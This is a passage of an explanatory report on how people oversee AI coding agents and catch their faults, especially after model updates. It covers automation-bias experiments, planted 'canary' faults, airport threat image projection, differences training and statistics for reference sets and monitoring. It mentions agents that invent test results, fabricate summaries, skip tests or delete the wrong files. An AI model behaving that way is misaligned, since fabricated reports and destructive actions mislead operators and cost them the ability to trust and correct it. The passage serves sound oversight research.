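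All the students had learned to find faults by hand, and the experimenters warned them that the assistant might fail. The assistant worked perfectly throughout training for half of the students but missed two of the ten faults for the rest. After each practice run, the experimenter told this second group how well they had detected faults.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the assistant handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the assistant missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it. The first group seems to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the second had learned in training, but trained operators experience their first failure where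 it can do no harm.

The benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the assistant gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the system more often when everything seemed normal, but did not check diagnoses more thoroughly.

An earlier experiment by the same Berlin group found the opposite pattern. People who had seen the system give wrong diagnoses in training later checked its diagnoses more carefully, but were no more watchful between alarms. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

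If the same is true of AI agents, an engineer who has practised with an agent that invents test results may learn to check test results but still not notice when the agent deletes the wrong files. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every automated function. That is feasible for an assistant that only raises alarms and diagnoses faults, but a coding agent can fail in many more ways, and an update may add new ones.

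Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested how long the effect of one failure lasts. The 88 engineering students used a similar assistant, and for half of them its first diagnosis was wrong. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Overall, 9 of the 44 students with no earlier failure accepted it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had experienced one.

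| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the shorter sessions. The benefit may therefore wear off, as the effect of a visible failure seemed to do in the coding agent experiment, but the numbers are too small to be sure. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced a failure still looked up more of the readings they needed, an average of 97% compared with 92%, without taking measurably longer.

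Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had looked up all the readings they needed to reject it, and most of those 5 seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Training that only makes people check more would not have helped them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* goes further and concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. These results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since a few people made the error even after experiencing a failure.

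Bahner and colleagues counted missed faults but not false alarms, so we can't calculate sensitivity (d′) from their results. The extra checking suggests that students gathered more evidence, which should raise sensitivity, but they may also have become more suspicious.

The closest evidence from a current AI system is in *Looks Fine to Me*, where programmers caught more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had done. The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

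### Fake threats in real baggage

A *seeded fault* is a fault that someone deliberately adds to an operator's workload to train them or measure how well they detect faults. Airports have used seeded faults for decades under the name *threat image projection*. While a screener inspects an X-ray of a passenger's bag, software sometimes adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake image. Otherwise, staff search the bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), a message also appears when a screener misses a fake threat.

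The method is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect, since real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one. It also tells screeners when they have missed something, feedback that the engineer with the coding agent rarely gets.

The largest dataset comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 professional screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. To find out whether the results also held for real threats, they compared them with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people posing as passengers tried to get prohibited items past the X-ray.

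Screeners who caught more fake threats also caught more of the real items in covert tests. Screeners caught 79% of these real items on average. The odds of catching one were nearly 1.5 times as high for a screener one standard deviation better at spotting fake threats, which would raise 79% to about 85%. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research that found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, but their own study is much larger, so it is the better guide.

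This shows that fake threats can identify the better screeners, but it doesn't show that they improve screeners' performance. The average hit rate on fake threats rose over the four years, which may be because screeners became more skilled or because the airport chose better recruits. Screeners may also have learned to recognise the pictures, since each of the two machine types drew on a library of about 1,000 images and the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. A trial could separate these explanations by comparing screeners who are shown fake threats with screeners who aren't, and using covert tests to measure the result.

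The data also had no usable false-alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system did not record those reasons separately. A screener who became more willing to press the button would therefore seem to have improved. Some systems show prepared images of whole bags, including bags with no threat, so false alarms can be measured. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to include some sessions that an expert has already checked and found normal.

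### Do seeded faults resemble real ones?

If operators can recognise planted faults by their appearance, they may become good at finding those and no better at finding real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners rated a representative sample of images from an airport. They found signs of digital editing in 24% of the images, an unrealistic scenario in 26%, and at least one of these problems in 34%. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray.

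In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested whether these clues helped. They asked 83 professional screeners to inspect images with and without the fake threats. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but those that seemed to pass through another object were not, perhaps because people have to notice a threat before they can see that its position is impossible. About one image in six had the angle problem. The researchers estimate that without it, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

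A bigger problem was that many fake threats were in bags that were too easy to search. When the researchers left out the simplest bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Someone smuggling a real bomb would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the detection rate for fake threats probably overstates how often screeners would catch real ones, even if the fakes look convincing.

Planted errors in an agent's work could be unrealistic in the same two ways. An error that a person writes might differ in style from the agent's code. It might also be too simple, such as a misspelt variable name, when the agent's real errors are misunderstandings of the task. A supplier could avoid both problems by reusing errors the agent has made, but these would become less realistic after an update, because the new model may make different errors. Airports don't have this problem, because a knife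 looks much the same after a software update.

### Planting errors in an agent's work

Mitchell and colleagues propose seeded faults, or "canaries", for people who oversee AI agents. A company would plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether the overseer caught them. An overseer who missed one could be given a break, other work or retraining. One advantage is that the method doesn't rely on tired people to notice that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues made the proposal in a position paper and did not test it.

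They suggest a similar test for the agent itself, such as asking it to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted. If the agent invents a summary, that failure might also give overseers more realistic practice than an error written by a person.

Planting faults makes anomalies seem more common than they are, partly on purpose. Take the observer with a d′ of 2.5 who wants only to be right as often as possible. If 1 session in 1,000 is anomalous, the formula for the best criterion gives a hit rate of about 7%. Suppose her company makes 29 more of every 1,000 sessions anomalous, for a total of 3%. If she treats planted and real faults alike, her best hit rate becomes 44%, and her false-alarm rate rises from almost nothing to 0.4%. In 1,000 sessions she would raise about 17 alarms:

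- about 13 for planted faults
- about 4 for normal sessions
- on average, fewer than one for the real fault

She would be much more likely to catch the real fault, although her sensitivity hasn't changed. The gain depends on the company continuing to plant faults that she can't tell from real ones. If the planting stopped, the 44% would be a poor estimate of the share of faults she would catch.

Buser and colleagues warn that if airport screeners encounter only fake threats, they may wrongly assume that a bag is safe as soon as the system tells them it contains no fake. An engineer who has learned that nearly all the faults she finds are planted could make the same mistake when she reports something odd and receives the message "not a test". Regular covert tests reduce this risk at airports by making screeners expect real items too.

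A seeded fault in code could also reach customers if nobody notices it, whereas a missed fake bomb just disappears from the screen. The company would have to record each fault and remove it before anyone used the code, along with anything the agent or the engineer had since built on it. Seeding faults in copies of finished tasks might be safer, though people could learn to recognise those as tests.

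Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that recording what overseers catch is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. An engineer whose bonus depended on catching planted errors might search for those and neglect everything else.

The paper also proposes signs of declining attention that a company could check for without planting faults. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, people may disagree with the agent less often as they tire, and they may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous because an operator who knows a system well may also review its work faster and disagree with it less. A planted fault has a known right answer, so missing one is clearer evidence.

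For longer-term training, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, learn which errors to expect, and learn to recognise when their attention is fading. Practising without AI would address Bainbridge's concern that supervisors lose the skills they need. The two programming experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether such skills help people catch an AI system's errors.

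### How many seeded faults are enough?

Suppose the engineer's company plants 20 errors in a month and she catches 14, or 70%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If she catches 17 of 20 after a training course, her score rises to 85%, but the interval runs from about 64% to 95%, which overlaps the first. The course may have helped, or she may have had an easier or luckier month.

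If the course raised her hit rate from 70% to 80%, the company would need to plant about 290 errors before it and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At five a week, each set would take more than a year. The supplier would probably have updated the agent several times by then.

A company could get an answer sooner by pooling engineers' results. If 15 engineers each received 20 planted errors and together caught 70%, the confidence interval would be roughly 65% to 75%, or somewhat wider if their abilities differed a lot. That is precise enough to estimate the group's hit rate, but 20 errors each are too few to learn much about any one engineer.

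Comparing individual airport screeners requires many more fake threats. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. Reaching 0.7, a common minimum, required 93 fake threats per screener in the first half-year. It required 189 in the last, because by then most screeners were catching nearly all of them and their scores were hard to tell apart. For decisions that affect a person, such as compulsory retraining, experts recommend at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.9 required between 357 and 728 fake threats.

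A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, gives the reliability of a longer or shorter test:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is the new length divided by the old one. If 100 planted faults give a reliability of 0.7, then 20 give 0.14 / 0.44, or about 0.32, so about two-thirds of the variation between engineers' scores would be due to chance. A company that used 20 planted faults to decide who needed retraining would often choose the wrong people, though it could still discuss each missed fault with the engineer.

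### Teaching people where a model fails

Operators could learn where a model tends to fail before they start work, instead of discovering it through mistakes. In 2022, the computer scientist Hussein Mozannar and colleagues developed a method for choosing which examples to show them. They assumed that a person who sees how a model does on one question will expect it to do the same on similar ones. Their software then picked a small set of examples that should teach such a person the most.

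Researchers tested this on crowd workers who answered questions about written passages with a model's help. Those who drew the right lessons from the examples did better afterwards, though they may simply have been more attentive.

In 2023, Mozannar and different colleagues turned the lessons into written rules. Their software searched for groups of similar cases where people relied on a model too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. One rule might be to ignore the AI when looking for traffic lights on a highway at night. People practised on examples from each group, received feedback and saw the rule.

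This training raised people's accuracy by about 5% when they looked for traffic lights in images with an AI's help. It had no clear benefit when they answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help, perhaps because that model's errors were harder to sum up in a rule. Similarly, players of the assembly-line game barely learned when to trust Marvin if its errors were inconsistent. Recommendations about when to rely on the AI did not help people who hadn't been trained first.

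The language-model result is more relevant to the engineer, although the model in that experiment is now old. A rule such as "check anything that involves time zones" might help her, but only if the agent's errors are concentrated there. The training teaches people where answers tend to be wrong, so it wouldn't prepare her for an agent that starts doing correct work in a strange way.

After an update, some of the rules operators were taught may be wrong. Software finds these rules, so a supplier could rerun the software on the new model and teach only what had changed. The most urgent changes to teach would be new errors in work that operators had learned to trust. The supplier would need many cases with known right answers, and ideally a record of the cases in which people had trusted the old model. Nobody appears to have tested whether this kind of training helps experienced users recover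 from an update.

### Retraining pilots when an aircraft changes

Aviation has a formal system for this problem. When a manufacturer produces a new version of an aircraft, pilots who already fly the old one take *differences training*, which covers only what has changed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades it by how much practice pilots need:

| Level | Typical training |
|---|---|
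| A | Reading, such as a bulletin or new manual pages |
| B | Taught material, such as a video or computer course |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular aircraft systems |
| D | Practice on a device that can reproduce whole manoeuvres |
| E | Practice in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself |

The FAA assigned level B to the Boeing 737 MAX, so pilots of the previous 737 could qualify with a short computer course. The course did not cover MCAS, a new flight-control function that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to low-speed flight and greatly increased how far it could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS.

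In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots did not know MCAS existed, and all 189 people on board died. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. A crew could therefore recover without understanding the cause, but only if it found the right response in time.

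Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the procedure. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Its crew had switched off the motor as instructed but could not regain control. When the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in 2020, it required simulator training as well as changes to MCAS.

The two crashes had several causes, including a design that let one faulty sensor activate MCAS, so we can't tell from them how much difference better training would have made. But they show that the grading system depends on the manufacturer telling the regulator what has changed. They also suggest that a written notice is a poor substitute for practice, just as a warning did little to help the students using the spacecraft simulator.

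An AI supplier could use similar grades of training, giving operators a short notice when an update changes a model's tone and supervised practice when an agent has begun to delete files without asking. Practice could be cheaper than in aviation because operators can try the new model on old tasks and don't need a simulator.

The comparison with aviation fails mainly because AI systems change often and people know little about each change in advance. Airlines may fly one version of an aircraft for decades, whereas Anthropic made its three damaging changes to Claude Code within about six weeks. Two hours of training for every monthly update would take each operator 24 hours a year. Many users of coding agents also have no employer or regulator to make them attend.

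Differences training can cover only the changes that a supplier has found, so an operator would still need some way to notice the others. Boeing knew about MCAS and could have put it in the course, but Anthropic could not have taught users to expect the effects of a bug it did not know one of its changes contained. Even when an update works as planned, engineers cannot list every way a new language model will behave differently.

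## Which displays and release practices help operators after an update?

The best-tested practice is to show people the situations in which the old and new versions of a system behave most differently. In one experiment, this made participants much better at rejecting harmful updates, but they took part online and worked with a simple game agent. The other practices rest mostly on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

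| Practice | What the operator sees | What it should correct | Tested with users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice or change log | A message or dated list of changes | Not knowing that an update has happened | Only indirectly |
| Summary of differences | Examples where the versions behave differently | Habits of trust and checking learned from the old version | Yes, with a simple game agent |
| Old and new side by side | Both versions' work on the same task | Mistaking a hard task for a worse model | A diary study of ten people, with no test of what they learned |
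| Version pinning | No change until the customer chooses one | Having to relearn at a bad moment | Apparently not |
| Staged release | The new version, for a few operators at first | Faults that reach everyone at once | Apparently not |
| Fixed reference set | Saved tasks whose results have changed | Relying on memory or on a different mix of tasks | Apparently not |
| Chart with control limits | A measurement over time, with its normal range marked | Overreacting to chance, or missing a slow change | Apparently not |

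### Notices and change logs

An update notice prompts operators to ask whether their sense of normal behaviour is still right. "Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" by Saleema Amershi and colleagues advises designers to notify users of changes. A change log lists the notices by date, so an engineer who sees odd behaviour on Thursday can look up what changed on Wednesday.

Mohanty and colleagues point out that such guidelines include little advice on what a notice should contain. They suggest describing the effect on people's work instead of abstract claims such as "better accuracy". The engineer would learn little from "improved coding performance". If she read that the agent now edits more files per task and runs tests only at the end, she would know what to stop treating as abnormal and what to check.

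A log also has to identify versions exactly. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of open-source chat models, recommends that every published test score include the model's exact version or release date and the date of the test. It treats any change to the model's weights, size, training recipe or way of formatting text as a new release that needs fresh tests. A log for a coding agent would also need to cover its instructions, default settings and tools, since Anthropic traced the Claude Code complaints of early 2026 to changes outside the model itself.

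People may not read update notices. Some Claude Code users missed the dialog box that announced a lower effort setting. Mohanty and colleagues cite research in which unclear update messages confused owners of smart-home devices. A supplier could instead show the notice when it becomes relevant, for example above the first unusually large edit, but nobody appears to have tested this.

A notice can also raise trust without good reason. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, cite research in which simply telling people that a model had been updated helped repair their trust after a failure. Restoring trust helps if the update fixed the fault, but otherwise it does harm.

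Makers of medical devices in the United States have more detailed advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets a manufacturer make preapproved changes without seeking separate authorisation for each significant one (Foley & Lardner, *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*). For devices that use AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends labelling that tells users the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance. It also recommends that manufacturers plan how they will inform users of changes.

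The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to identify foreseeable updates, specify and validate them in advance, and carry them out exactly as planned. An update that follows its plan can still have unforeseen side effects, as in Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke example.

### Showing where the versions differ

Even an accurate written summary of an update can fail to help operators. Hatherley notes that developers often neglect to revise a model's documentation after an update, and that comparisons of overall performance may be too broad to guide a particular decision. For example, a doctor who reads that accuracy rose by two points still doesn't know whether to trust the model's advice about her current patient.

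Solomon and colleagues tested demonstrations instead, with 280 people recruited through Prolific. Participants watched an agent move around a grid, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing them for red balls, lava and every step. They corrected moves they disagreed with, and software then picked a replacement from a small bank of ready-made agents to match their corrections. Each person went through five updates. The researchers warned everyone that an update could make the agent better or worse.

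One group got only a text notice and moved to the new agent automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the agents on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

The last method worked best. When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the most different board correctly rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The first group was also slightly better at accepting good updates. If we treat a harmful update as the anomaly, this group had more hits without more false alarms, so their sensitivity was higher and they weren't merely more suspicious.

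Participants' opinions would have been a poor guide for choosing a display. They gave the two methods nearly equal satisfaction ratings, and thought the board they had corrected showed the effect of their feedback more clearly.

In the experiment, people who got only a notice ended up with agents that averaged 8.1 points, compared with 9.8 for those who saw the most different board. But the notice-only group also couldn't reject an update, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the demonstration and how much from having a choice.

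The method would be harder to apply to a coding agent. The researchers could find the most informative board because they had an exact score for every game, but no single score covers everything an engineer wants from an agent. Showing only the largest difference can also mislead. If an update gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses five on the 18th, it is better overall, but the demonstration would show only the loss. A supplier could reduce this problem by showing both large gains and large losses, along with how often each occurs.

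Hatherley discusses explanations that would also cover why two versions differ, which would address update opacity directly. However, participants in the grid experiment made better choices after seeing what the agents did, with no explanation of why.

### Keeping the old version available

If the supplier keeps the old version running, the engineer can give both versions the same task. This avoids a problem in the photo experiment, where people compared models that had worked on different photos. In the diary study, one user found a match that the old model ranked second and the new model didn't list, while another user found the reverse. Each comparison was informative, but the users formed conflicting theories, which suggests that unrestricted access to both versions doesn't by itself teach people how they differ. With a language model, a single pair of answers may also differ by chance.

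*Version pinning* keeps a customer on a specific dated version of a model until they choose to move. This gives the engineer time to try the new version on old tasks before she depends on it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how people reacted to model releases in Reddit discussions, recommends keeping established models available during transitions where possible. It did not test whether pinning helped anyone catch faults.

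Pinning a model's version doesn't stop the software around it from changing. A customer who had pinned Claude's version in March 2026 could still have been affected by the bug that discarded its earlier reasoning. Pinning also delays fixes, and an operator who skips three updates will get all their changes at once when the supplier retires the old version.

In a *staged release*, the supplier gives the new version to a small share of users first. Most operators see no change, and the supplier can compare complaints from users of the old and new versions while it is still easy to reverse the update. The first stage has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one session in 1,000, a first stage of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of containing no faulty session. If users notice only 40% of faulty sessions, the chance that nobody reports the fault rises to 67%.

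The supplier also has to decide what to tell the first group. Saying nothing makes the update silent for them, but if the supplier announces it, some users may report differences because they expect to find them. The supplier should therefore send the same announcement to some users who still have the old version.

A supplier can also make an update less disruptive by training the new model to avoid errors the old one didn't make. None of these practices shows which of the engineer's own tasks have changed, so she needs a record of those tasks.

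### A fixed reference set

A *fixed reference set* is a collection of saved tasks that an operator or supplier reruns after each update:

1. Choose tasks from real work. Include some that the old version nearly always gets right, because operators have stopped checking those. Save the files, tools and instructions so that every run starts from the same point.
2. Run each task several times on the current version.
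3. Record the normal variation in how often each task passes, how many files the agent edits and how often it skips the tests.
4. After an update, run the same tasks again the same number of times.
5. Show operators the tasks whose results changed most, for better and for worse, with the old and new work side by side.

Suppose the engineer's company has 200 such tasks. The old version passed 180 of them in one run, and the new version passes 168:

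| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| 180 tasks the old version passed | 160 | 20 |
| 20 tasks the old version failed | 8 | 12 |

The simplest analysis treats the two runs as separate samples of 200 tasks. The pass rate fell from 90% to 84%, and the average of the two is 87%:

z = (0.90 − 0.84) / √(2 × 0.87 × 0.13 / 200) ≈ 1.8

If the update had made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). Many people would call that inconclusive.

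That analysis ignores the fact that both versions did the same tasks. A paired test, called McNemar's test, uses only the 28 tasks whose results changed:

z = (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) ≈ 2.3

The corresponding p is about 0.02, so the evidence of a decline is stronger although the totals are the same.

Pairing helps because tasks differ in difficulty. With two separate samples, one version might do worse because it happened to get harder tasks. The first formula includes this source of variation, and gives a typical chance gap of about 6.7 tasks. When both versions do the same tasks, difficulty can't explain the gap, and the typical chance gap falls to about 5.3. This reduction depends on the two versions getting the same result on most tasks. If their results were unrelated, we would expect about 29 new failures and 17 new passes, and pairing would not reduce the typical chance gap.

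*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes an exact form of the test, based on the share of disagreements in which the old version was right, here 20 of 28, or 71%. If the two versions were equally good, each would have an even chance of being right in any disagreement, and the old one would be right in 20 or more of 28 about 1.8% of the time. This figure counts only results that favour the old version, because the test is designed to detect only a decline. Counting equally lopsided results in both directions gives about 3.6%, so the quick formula slightly overstates the evidence.

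#### What repeated runs add

The paired test can show that the new version is worse overall, but not which tasks it got worse at. Suppose the old version always passes 160 of the tasks and passes each of the other 40 half the time. Two runs of the old version would differ on about 20 tasks, with about 10 new failures and 10 new passes. After the update, the engineer might therefore look for a pattern in failures that happened by chance.

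With ten runs of each task on each version, she can separate the two kinds. A task that went from 10 passes before the update to 2 afterwards has almost certainly changed, but one that went from 6 to 4 may not have. If nothing had changed, averaging ten runs would also reduce the typical gap between the two versions' totals from about 4.5 tasks to 1.4.

Running 200 tasks ten times still tests only 200 tasks, so she should compare each task's average and not treat the results as 2,000 independent tests. Extra runs also can't reveal a fault in work that the set doesn't cover. If a fault affects 1% of the kinds of task the agent does, 200 randomly chosen tasks have about a 13% chance of missing it, rising to 82% if it affects 0.1%. Any reference set that ran each task without stopping would have missed Anthropic's reasoning bug, which appeared only after an hour's break.

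Where people have to judge the results, they should rate old and new work mixed together, without dates. Otherwise, a rise in their standards could look like the agent getting worse. Unchanged models helped to correct for the same problem in the Chatbot Arena votes.

### Charts for the following weeks

Some changes appear only after an update has been in use for a while. A *control chart* can show them by plotting a measurement over time against two *control limits* that mark its normal range. Factories have used these charts since the 1920s.

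In the example above, the unchanged version passes an average of 180 tasks per run, with a standard deviation of about 3. Limits are commonly set three standard deviations from the average, which here gives a normal range of about 171 to 189. The result of 168 after the update falls outside that range. The engineer would have a reason not to react to a result of 175, because it is within the limits.

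She could draw a second line for her everyday work, such as the share of sessions in which the agent skips the tests. If both lines move, the system has probably changed. If only the everyday line moves, her work may have changed, or the system may have a fault that the saved tasks don't cover. If neither moves but she is rejecting more of the agent's work, her own standard may have shifted.

The limits need to stay fixed. If software recalculated them from the latest month's data, a slow change, such as edits that grow by 10% a month, might never cross them.

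### When should a detector accept new behaviour as normal?

Software can watch many measurements at once and raise an alarm when one leaves its normal range. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that every such detector needs a specification of what counts as a change. After an update, somebody has to decide when to replace the old specification with a new one.

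Suppose a detector checks 200 of a company's agent sessions a day and flags any with edits above a size limit. Under the old version, 1% of sessions exceeded the limit, so operators got two alarms a day. The new version normally makes larger edits, so 20% of its sessions exceed the limit. Until someone resets the limit, operators will get 40 alarms a day, nearly all for behaviour that is now normal.

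Resetting the detector too early is also dangerous. Suppose the new version has a fault that makes it skip the tests in one session in ten. If the company retrains the detector on the first day's sessions, the detector will learn to treat skipped tests as normal and will stop raising alarms about them, even though the fault continues.

*Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (Malacarne, Hoel-Høiseth and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that a national mobile operator uses on its core network. In one case, the network began to reject many more messages of a certain type. Engineers matched the timing to a planned change meant to reduce traffic caused by a partner's server. They accepted the higher level as the new baseline and took no other action.

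In another case, more calls than usual were ending because they had reached the maximum length. The operator had moved to a new platform, and someone had mistakenly set a shorter limit on it than on the old one. Engineers corrected the setting and the alarms subsided. In both cases the shift followed a change to the network, so a rule that automatically accepted new behaviour after planned work could have hidden this mistake.

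A third case involved a public warning message that woke many phones at once and overloaded part of the network. The change in workload was temporary, and a detector retrained during the emergency might have learned to treat an overload as normal.

These are selected incidents, and Malacarne and colleagues had no complete record of faults, so they could not calculate how many the detector missed. The incidents do show why engineers had to investigate the cause before deciding what to accept.

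Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, measured the cost of never updating a detector. They used 67 records of traffic to Yahoo's services in which experts had labelled the anomalies. These are average results for one detector, which the researchers retrained on the most recent data:

| When the researchers retrained the detector | Anomalies caught | Alarms that were real |
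|---|---|---|
| Never | 49% | 38% |
| When a second program signalled a change | 55% | 45% |
| Every week | 59% | 46% |

Weekly retraining worked best here, but a company can't safely conclude that it should retrain its detectors every week. The researchers removed known anomalies from the training data, which kept this detector from learning faults as normal. After an AI update, nobody yet knows which new behaviours are faults, so a company can't remove them in the same way. Retraining also made a different detector worse, reducing the share of anomalies it caught from 36% to 23%.

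To be cautious, the company could accept the coding agent's new behaviours one at a time. It could accept larger edits once someone has connected them to the update, read a sample and found them harmless, and seen their size hold steady for a week or two. It would keep the old limit for skipped tests. Meanwhile, the detector could combine the 40 daily alarms into one message that edits have been larger since Tuesday's update. The company could also keep a copy of the old baseline, so that it could restore it if it later found that it had accepted a fault.

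### Too many alarms

*Alarm fatigue* occurs when people receive so many false or unimportant alarms that they stop responding properly to any of them. They may want stronger evidence before acting, or stop reading the alarms altogether. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues argue that false alarms from an outdated detector also make engineers doubt it and reluctant to use it, though they did not measure this effect.

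Adding more charts increases the number of false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, a chart with one point a day raises a false alarm about once a year. Twenty unrelated charts would raise one about every two and a half weeks. Shen and colleagues warn that monitoring many measurements can overwhelm engineers, and they regard it as an open question how to do so without flagging too many cases or missing important ones.

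Engineers who used the mobile network detector found it acceptable for only 60–70% of alarms to be real, as long as the false ones were easy to inspect and helped them stay aware of the network. They cared most about whether an alarm led to a useful decision.

That standard is hard to meet when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agent sessions are anomalous and a detector catches 8 of them. For 60% of its alarms to be real, it can raise only about 5 false alarms in the 990 normal sessions, a rate of roughly 0.5%. That would require a d′ of about 3.4. The operator in the first section had a false-alarm rate of 5% and a d′ of 2.5.

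A better display can reduce the work each alarm creates. The network software sorts anomalies into five levels of severity and adds them up across the network, so engineers first see when many things went wrong together and then look into the details. They treat occasional small peaks as background. This suits faults that disturb many measurements at once, such as a transmission problem that affected about 30 sites in one area. It is less suitable for a coding agent, where a single serious action, such as deleting the wrong file, might barely change the total. An agent's display would need to show such actions separately.
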